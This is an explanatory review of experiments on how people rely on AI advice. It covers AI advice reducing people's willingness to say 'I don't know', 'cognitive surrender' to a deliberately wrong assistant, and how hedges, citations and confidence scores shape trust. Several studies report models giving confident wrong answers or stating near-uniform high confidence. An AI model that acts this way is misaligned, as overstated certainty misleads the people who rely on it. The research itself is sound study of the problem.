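Someone who doubts both her own answer and the system's can decline to answer. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports how often people did this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer.

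The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while those who could consult the model withheld 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and withholding fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in search engines, and withholding fell from 35% to 1%.

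Participants also became less accurate and much more confident. When no money depended on their answers, they got 27.5% right without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the average rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

The fourth experiment shows where the extra errors came from. Half of the participants could consult the AI, and half of each group had money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, and they saw a reminder of this rule at every question. The table gives the results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

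| Condition | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI, no money at stake | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, money at stake | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI, money at stake | 16 | 76 | 8 |

When no money was at stake, people gave 47 more wrong answers per 100 with access to AI than without it. They withheld 30 fewer answers and gave 17 fewer right ones, so some people must have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have worked out.

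Participants did slightly better when money was at stake. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, answered more questions correctly, and declined to answer more often. But on these averages, a participant with AI would still lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without AI and nothing for one who declined every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that used money. In the fourth experiment, money raised withholding by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference well within chance. In the third experiment, which explained the payment rule only once, money had no detectable effect on withholding.

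The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so the 9.2% doesn't measure how accurate people are with AI in ordinary use. On questions that the model usually gets right, the same readiness to answer would have raised accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether withholding would fall as much on those questions.

The choice of questions also limits what the experiments can show about the participants' judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that someone had chosen the questions to defeat the model. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these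 had some reason to expect a right answer.

The researchers suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their figures could also be explained more simply by participants overestimating their chance of being right. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5%, but only 17% of their answers were right. Most of them probably thought that answering was a good bet, in which case their threshold needn't have changed.

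The measure of withholding judgement was also strict. The coders counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, even if the participant had just copied the AI's suggestion and added a question mark. Some participants who still felt doubt will therefore have been counted as answering.

### Wrong advice, time pressure and felt confidence

The film questions can't show what people gain by following advice, because the AI system's answers were nearly always wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant that was right about half the time. They were testing for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

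Participants answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult or ignore an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short justification.

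Participants without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set up to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set up to give the wrong one. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure excludes the questions on which participants never opened the chat. If we include them, participants consulted the assistant and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of the questions where it would have given one. Even this overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure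 of the harm.

Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Those who happened to get more wrong advice weren't reliably less confident. In another of the experiments, participants rated their confidence after each question, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between questions with right and wrong advice. Confidence still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since an extra 10 points went with 22% higher odds of being right.

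People may not notice how much the AI has contributed to their work. Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues with 246 participants and questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Help from a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

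Shaw and Nave found that time pressure made people worse at puzzles but no more likely to follow bad advice from an AI assistant. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered participants' accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, those with the time limit followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without one. Those with the limit also opened the chat slightly less often.

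Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). They therefore relied on the assistant more appropriately, although they still followed most of its wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback because participants received both. Money alone did less in the film experiments, but thinking harder was also less useful there, since a participant can work out the price of a ball but not the colour of a turtle in a film she hasn't seen.

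### Reasonable trust and saved effort

Following advice without checking it can be a good policy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it, even though the assistant was wrong half of the time. If people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, an assistant that was right on more than about 36% of these puzzles would leave them better off on average. Most people are used to chatbots that do much better than that. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

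Even reasonable trust doesn't justify certainty. If a source is right nine times in ten, a person should be about 90% sure of each answer, and less sure on questions the source is likely to get wrong. Participants in the film experiments knew the questions were about tiny visual details, yet few seem to have considered that a program trained mainly on text might not know those details.

People also sometimes follow a good source less than the account predicts. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told participants that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. Participants gave their own answers first, and 37.0% of these were right. They could change their answers after seeing the system's, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. If the 76% held for these puzzles, they could have done much better by accepting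 all the system's answers. The surer they were of their first answer, the less often they switched to the system's.

In that study and in Colombatto and Fleming's experiment on advice, participants answered before seeing the advice. In the film and bat-and-ball experiments, where deference was much greater, participants could see the AI's answer before forming their own. Perhaps committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice, but the tasks also differed, so this comparison can't establish that.

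People treat AI answers as settled partly to save effort. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less and did better when the assistant was wrong. In the film experiments, paying people for accuracy led them to consult AI less. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which those who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reports, so easier tasks might explain the lower effort.

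But wanting to save effort doesn't explain why people felt surer. Someone who copies an answer to finish a survey quickly could still report a confidence of 30, yet participants with AI reported 76. The time limit result also doesn't fit this explanation well, because the limit made it harder to work out an answer and people still didn't follow wrong advice more often.

### Fluent explanations

Fluent prose could make people more confident in an AI's answer if they take a well-written explanation as a sign that the answer is right. To test explanations separately from answers, Cohen and colleagues had 27 participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the puzzle had influenced the system.

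| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation raised confidence by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale and did not improve accuracy. These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of prose. According to Koch's summary, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations had a similar effect on users' confidence in AI answers.

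Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave all of them AI answers, 60% of which were right. The group that saw only the answers scored 48.5%. The group that also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

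This is probably because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. If the AI explains that a conclusion follows from the second premise, she can look at that premise. But an explanation of a visual puzzle may refer to a rotation or pattern that is as hard to verify as the puzzle is to solve. The tenant's case is closer to the visual puzzle, since an explanation of why appeals have short time limits might make her surer of "28 days" but would not let her check the number.

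Fluency can't be the only reason people treat AI answers as settled. Colombatto and Fleming's agents produced no prose. In the first film experiment, withholding still fell from 36% to 6% even though the researchers had told the model to answer briefly.

### Deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. Psychologists were using the term for automated aids by the 1990s. It covers errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that earlier research found fewer errors of commission among people who were accountable for their accuracy, and they see a parallel in the effect of the payments in their own study.

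Shaw and Nave see cognitive surrender as something broader, in which the user stops reasoning altogether. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their larger theory, in which AI is a third mode of human thought alongside intuition and deliberation. The experiments recorded whether people opened the chat, what they answered and how sure they were. These data can be explained without a third mode, and they can't distinguish someone who stopped reasoning from someone who thought about the AI's justification and found it convincing.

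There is good evidence that people treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought an algorithm was more confident than a person who behaved identically, and they took the algorithm's advice more often. Koch reports that in an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, just knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests.

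But people don't defer to machines on everything. The label made no overall difference when the task was to read emotions. Koch also describes a study by He and colleagues in which people who overestimated their own competence ignored AI advice they should have taken. A belief that machines are good at a particular kind of task explains deference better than "automation bias", which is mostly a name for it. When Colombatto and Fleming changed that belief experimentally, attributed confidence changed too.

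A version of the trust account is therefore the most plausible. People seem to have a general impression that AI is good with facts and to apply it even to questions that AI answers badly. An answer that expresses no uncertainty gives them no reason to trust it less. They probably also accept answers because doing so saves effort and because the explanations are persuasive.

It is less clear whether people would treat a human expert differently. Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers behind the film experiments, told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, while his participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". Research on human advice supports his claim about human advisers, finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. But none of the film experiments included a human adviser, and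 some answers, such as hairstyles, have no midpoint for participants to move towards. A fairer test would show two groups the same wrong answers, attributed to an AI for one group and to a film critic for the other.

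## What happens when a model says in words that it is unsure?

When a model says it is unsure, people are less confident in its answer and less likely to accept it. In some experiments they made better decisions, and in others the main effect was that they rejected more correct answers. The outcome depends on whether the model hedges mainly when it is wrong and whether the reader has another way to find the right answer.

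### Medical questions and a hedging search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

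One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
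| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all three measures, while the impersonal group didn't on any. People without AI were the most accurate, which isn't surprising since the AI was wrong half the time. First-person hedges closed most of the accuracy gap between them and the other participants.

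They did so mainly by reducing overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges accepted its answer 67% of the time. In the first-person group, people accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of those that had one. Even 48% is well above the 35% of people without AI who reached the same wrong answer. When the AI was right, participants were nearly as accurate with a hedge (89%) as without one (92%). This breakdown was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the figures in the table.

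The hedges were placed at random, so the improvement in accuracy probably came from people being prompted to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Searching worked well on these questions, as the score of the group without AI shows. The first-person group also did about as well on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges may have made people more careful in general.

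Users would gain less from a model saying it is unsure if the model were more accurate. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, someone who ignored it and relied on a search that was right 74% of the time would have done worse than someone who followed it. The participants were also more attentive than many users would be, since the researchers discarded 252 of 656 completed responses for failing quality checks set in advance.

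### "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear"

There is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't, though the table might suggest it. When Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. On the hedged answers themselves, the impersonal wording seems to have had the larger effect. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with the impersonal wording, and from 79.5% to 73.4% with the first-person wording. When the AI was right, accuracy also fell further with the impersonal wording, from 95% to 83%.

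The two wordings seem to mean different things to readers. When the researchers asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was hard (51.5% against 41.3%). The tenant may look up the tribunal's rules if she reads "I'm not sure, but I think it's 28 days", but if she reads "It's not clear, but it seems like 28 days", she may conclude that the rules themselves are unclear and that looking them up won't help.

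Kim and colleagues suggest that putting a message in the first person strengthens its effect. They cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that a personal hedge such as "I feel like" persuades people more than "It feels like". If so, users would take a first-person warning more seriously, but "I'm sure" would also reassure them more than it should.

### What models know and what readers think they know

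If a hedge reflected the model's own confidence, it could do more than remind people to check the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of that confidence ordinary answers convey in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities, then showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice academic questions, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions.

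The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and guessing scores 0.5. Most of the information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach readers. People were also too confident in the multiple-choice answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, their confidence had a calibration error of about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

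In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step in the wording, for every model and type of question. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Confidence also rose with length, but people who read long explanations were no better at picking out the right answers than those who read short ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word replies.

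A long explanation can partly offset the hedge before it. A system that writes "I'm not sure" and then gives three confident paragraphs of reasons will probably leave the reader more certain than if it had stopped after the first sentence.

Steyvers and colleagues then reused their data to examine what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each participant had seen a mixture of wordings, assigned without regard to model confidence, so the researchers kept only the cases in which a "not sure" explanation went with low model confidence or a "sure" one with high model confidence. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, although their calibration error generally stayed above the model's.

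However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had only their own knowledge to fall back on, and it was worse than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

This is almost the reverse of the medical experiment. There, the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong, but people could search the internet, and their accuracy rose. In the matched cases here, people had informative hedges but no better source to consult. The tenant does have a better source, because she can read the tribunal's rules in ten minutes.

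### Which answers carry the hedge

For a reader who can't check an answer, a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and hedge 30 of the 100 answers.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A, hedged | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| System A, unhedged | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| System B, hedged | 15 | 15 | 50% |
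| System B, unhedged | 65 | 5 | 93% |

System A hedges at random. A user who rejects its hedged answers avoids 6 errors and loses 24 right answers, and the answers she keeps are no more reliable than the full set. If she does the same with System B, she avoids 15 errors and loses 15 right answers, and 93% of the answers she keeps are right.

If she checks the hedged answers instead, her 30 checks will find 6 errors with System A and 15 with System B. System A's hedges still help someone who would otherwise have checked nothing, which is probably what happened in the medical experiment. But she would do equally well by checking 30 of System A's answers at random.

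An unhedged answer from System B is still not certain, since 5 of the 70 are wrong.

System B's hedges have an AUROC of 0.78, which is realistic for current models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most model confidence signals score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. With signals this weak, withholding every doubtful answer would also remove many correct ones. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% this way would mean discarding more than half of its right answers. Hedging avoids this loss because the reader still sees the answer. But some models have much weaker confidence signals. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence for nearly everything, which would give developers little basis for deciding which answers to hedge.

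*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed and badly placed hedges. In its puzzle, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI system tries to pick it out from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the system has chosen. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each one. About 36% of the moves were right. The table leaves out a fifth group, which could see the board.

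| What participants read | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The hedges in the third row greatly reduced overreliance with little loss in acceptance of right moves, but the researchers used the answer key to place them, which no real system could do.

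In the last row, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its stated probabilities over the pieces. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by 7 points for wrong moves and 18 points for right ones. Neither fall was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that these hedges did harm. But people were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the hedges from the answer key.

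The reason is that the model placed its hedges hardly better than at random. Of the moves it flagged as uncertain, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. When the model hedged on a right move, participants accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who read the description alone. Participants also accepted more of the wrong moves that the model failed to flag (62% against 56%). That difference is small, but it suggests that when only some answers carry a warning, readers may treat the others as approved.

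In the second row, an exact description of the piece, with no hedge, reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. People could compare the description with the piece they had asked for. The tenant would get a similar benefit from "28 days from the date of the written decision, under the tribunal's own rules", because it names something she can look up.

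When summarising earlier work, Poelitz and colleagues say that hedges in the medical experiment lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. This is wrong for the first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. The two experiments are still compatible, since the puzzle participants could not search the internet.

### Hedges beside citations

Many AI systems now attach links to their answers. A link gives readers an easy way to check an answer when the model says it is unsure, but it can also reassure people who never open it. Sohn, Hong and Park studied hedges and links together in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025). Participants saw answers to obscure quiz questions, with or without "I'm not sure" at the start, and a button that opened either a source supporting the answer or an unrelated one.

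People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. Among the answers whose source they opened, they adopted 58% when the source matched the answer and 16% when it was unrelated. This fits the idea that hedges prompt people to check the source, and what they find then determines whether they adopt the answer.

But this was a pilot with six participants, and the researchers reported no significance tests. They also claim that the hedge reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated. Each of the four conditions had 60 answers. The hedge lowered the number adopted from 38 to 34 with matching sources and from 36 to 30 with unrelated ones, so the claim rests on a difference of two answers out of 240.

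The figures are also hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that people adopted almost every unchecked answer with an unrelated source, but only about 62% of the unchecked answers with a matching one. People who hadn't opened the source shouldn't have been able to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Averaging over six very different participants might explain part of the discrepancy.

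Sohn and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers, but they report how often people adopted answers only by whether the source matched. A right answer can come with an unrelated link, so the results don't show whether the hedge reduced overreliance. The increase in checking is most worth testing again with a larger group, particularly because the medical experiment found no reliable increase in clicks on links in hedged answers, even though people said they searched more.

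### What "likely" means to the reader

Steyvers and colleagues found that people put "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order. Agreeing on what each phrase means as a number is harder. "Likely" can reasonably mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another, and those two readers will act differently on the same sentence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to make words of uncertainty less ambiguous by defining them numerically. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked laypeople in 24 countries what probabilities such statements conveyed. In all 17 languages studied, their interpretations were closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed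 the numerical range beside the word, people's interpretations moved closer to the intended values, and they distinguished the terms more clearly.

If people read an AI system's wording in the same way, a reader might take "very likely" to mean 75% when the model is 95% confident, and "very unlikely" to mean 25% when the model's estimate is 5%. She would then rely too little on good answers and take remote possibilities too seriously. A developer could tune a model's phrases to match its confidence and still mislead users, because the tuning depends on someone's view of what number each phrase means, and users may have a different view. Intelligence agencies have official vocabularies for the same purpose, but they can at least train the people who use them.

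People also interpret a hedge based on what they know about the speaker. If a housing officer begins every sentence with "I think", his colleagues learn to ignore the phrase, but they notice it when it comes from someone who is usually blunt. Users could learn an AI system's habits too, but a new version of the model may hedge more or less often than the one they were used to.

Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer words to numbers and find words more intuitive, and that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty. Words also fit into a conversation without an extra display. These are good reasons for a chatbot to express uncertainty in words, although the climate study suggests also giving the number when a decision depends on it.

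### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

For facts and numbers in general, admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to trust, though developers might fear that users will lose faith in a system that keeps doing it. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The researchers told some participants that a figure, such as one about migration, was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Giving a numerical range reduced trust less.

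Those were mostly single figures in news-style reports, and readers probably expected the sources to know their subject. An AI system that hedges answer after answer is a different case. In the medical experiment, people rated the system's ability, honesty and goodwill about the same with and without hedges, but their willingness to use it varied. It was 3.25 out of 5 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant found the system "very non-committal". The fall with first-person hedges was significant, but the system hedged half of its answers at random, so people had reason to find it annoying.

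Hedges that better match the quality of a model's output might even increase trust. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a conversational system that recommended music and expressed its confidence through language and colour. The researchers varied how closely this confidence matched the quality of the recommendations. Accurate signals raised trust the most and didn't encourage overreliance, although some underreliance remained possible. A poor song recommendation wastes only a few minutes of the listener's time, so this result may not apply to medicine or law.

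More recent evidence suggests that users can respond well to moderate doubt. Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate. Participants still noticed when the level of uncertainty didn't match the accuracy of the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

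The benefit of medium uncertainty may not extend to all AI systems, because Codenames is an unusual test. A clue can point to several plausible words, so "it could be" often accurately describes a good guess, whereas the tenant's question has one right answer. The study also compared groups. If each group's assistant kept the same tone throughout, its wording couldn't have shown players which suggestions to doubt, and the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from players thinking a little longer before they followed a suggestion. A system that expressed moderate uncertainty about everything would be System A from the table above with a hedge on all 100 answers.

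A hedge could also increase trust, even if it was meant as a warning, because someone who takes it as a sign of honesty may follow the advice more readily. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the system expressed uncertainty to seem more human and thoughtful, or to protect its credibility. Kim and colleagues warn that people who spread false information could add hedges to make their text more persuasive.

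A company that chooses its wording by how much people want to come back has an incentive to drop first-person hedges. In the medical experiment, these hedges gave the most accurate results of the three AI conditions, but they were also the only wording that made people significantly less willing to use the system.

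## Do scores, colours and other confidence displays help people decide?

Confidence displays can change which AI answers people accept and which ones they check, but they have mostly failed to make people's decisions more accurate. Unlike a hedge, a display puts the system's doubt beside the answer, so a developer can add one without changing how the model writes. The tenant's "28 days" could come with any of these:

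| Display | What the tenant might see | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "80% confident" under the answer | The whole answer |
| Label | "High", "medium" or "low confidence" | The whole answer, in coarse steps |
| Marks on relations between claims | A diagram of the reasons for and against 28 days, each with its own score | Each step of the reasoning |
| Highlighted words | Red shading behind "28" | Each word |
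| Source indicator | An icon that opens the tribunal's rules | Where the answer came from, with no probability |

A label hides differences that matter when the stakes are high. If "high confidence" starts at 80%, answers at 81% and 99% look the same. For a tenant with £5,000 at stake, the expected loss could be up to £950 at 81% and up to £50 at 99%.

### Early experiments with scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as occupation and years of education. They made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI model's, and earned money for being right. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the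 model was right about similar people.

When shown confidence scores, participants switched to the model's prediction more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without scores they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction before seeing it. So people understood the scores and acted on them sensibly, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

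Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants had little to add to the model's predictions. They were right on 65% of the cases, against the model's 75%, and found the same cases hard. They therefore had no better answer when the model was unsure, and usually agreed with it already when it was sure. The researchers hid marital status, the most useful fact, from the model to give some participants an advantage, but this made no significant difference to how often participants switched. Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

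Explanations did no better. In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction, and they switched about equally often whether the model was sure or unsure. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

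The early evidence on scores is less negative than the evidence on explanations. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites the work by Bansal and colleagues as showing that numerical confidence can improve performance.

### When it pays to override a low score

Suppose an AI system gives a high confidence score to 60 of every 100 answers and a low score to the other 40. It is right on 95% of the high-scoring answers and 60% of the low-scoring ones. A user who accepts every high-scoring answer gets 57 right answers from that group, and her total depends on what she does with the other 40.

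| What she does with the 40 low-scoring answers | Right among the 40 | Right among all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts them | 24 | 81 |
| Uses her own answers, and is right on 70% | 28 | 85 |
| Uses her own answers, and is right on 55% | 22 | 79 |
| Looks them all up, and always finds the right answer | 40 | 97 |

The score is equally informative in every row. Overriding helps only if she is right on more than 60% of the low-scoring questions, and her accuracy on the others doesn't matter. She could get 80 of the 100 questions right and still do worse by overriding, if 58 of those were high-scoring and only 22 were low-scoring. The participants in the census experiment were probably in a similar position.

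She could also choose case by case between her own answer and the system's. How much this can help depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose she is right on 55% of the low-scoring cases and her errors are independent of the system's. Both are then wrong on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of those cases. If she picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would get about 33 of the 40 right, and about 90 overall. But if she is right only on cases that the system also gets right, she can't get more than 81 right overall, however she chooses.

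Confidence scores may not show users which answer is better when the scores come from different systems. In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams saw guesses from two AI systems, each with a score and an explanation. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The two scores weren't comparable because different people had built the systems, and each system produced its confidence differently.

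The teams made little use of the scores. A researcher judged from recordings of the games that teams had based only 2.2% of their revised answers on the scores, 54.8% on agreement between AI systems and 35.0% on their own knowledge. When teams followed the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they followed their own knowledge. This comparison probably makes the scores look worse than they were, because nobody assigned them at random and teams may have turned to them mainly when they had no other basis for an answer.

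If the tenant's system shows a low score, she should look up the rule instead of replacing the answer of 28 days with her own guess. A confidence display is most useful to someone like her, who has a reliable way to check but not enough time to check everything.

### Scoring the answer, its steps or its words

A long answer can contain statements with high and low model confidence, but a single score covers them all. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in smaller parts of an answer helps. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most laypeople, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web. Each of four groups of 48 saw a different display.

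- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- A second group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. The figure came from asking the model.
- A third group saw a diagram. The model had split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and had put a number on each.
- For the fourth group, red shading marked uncertain words, and pointing at a word showed its exact figure.

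Each word's score came from the model's probabilities for its tokens, multiplied together and corrected for length by taking a root. For example, a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71, the cube root of their product, and the reader sees an uncertainty of 29%.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Felt confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
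| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Relations between claims | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

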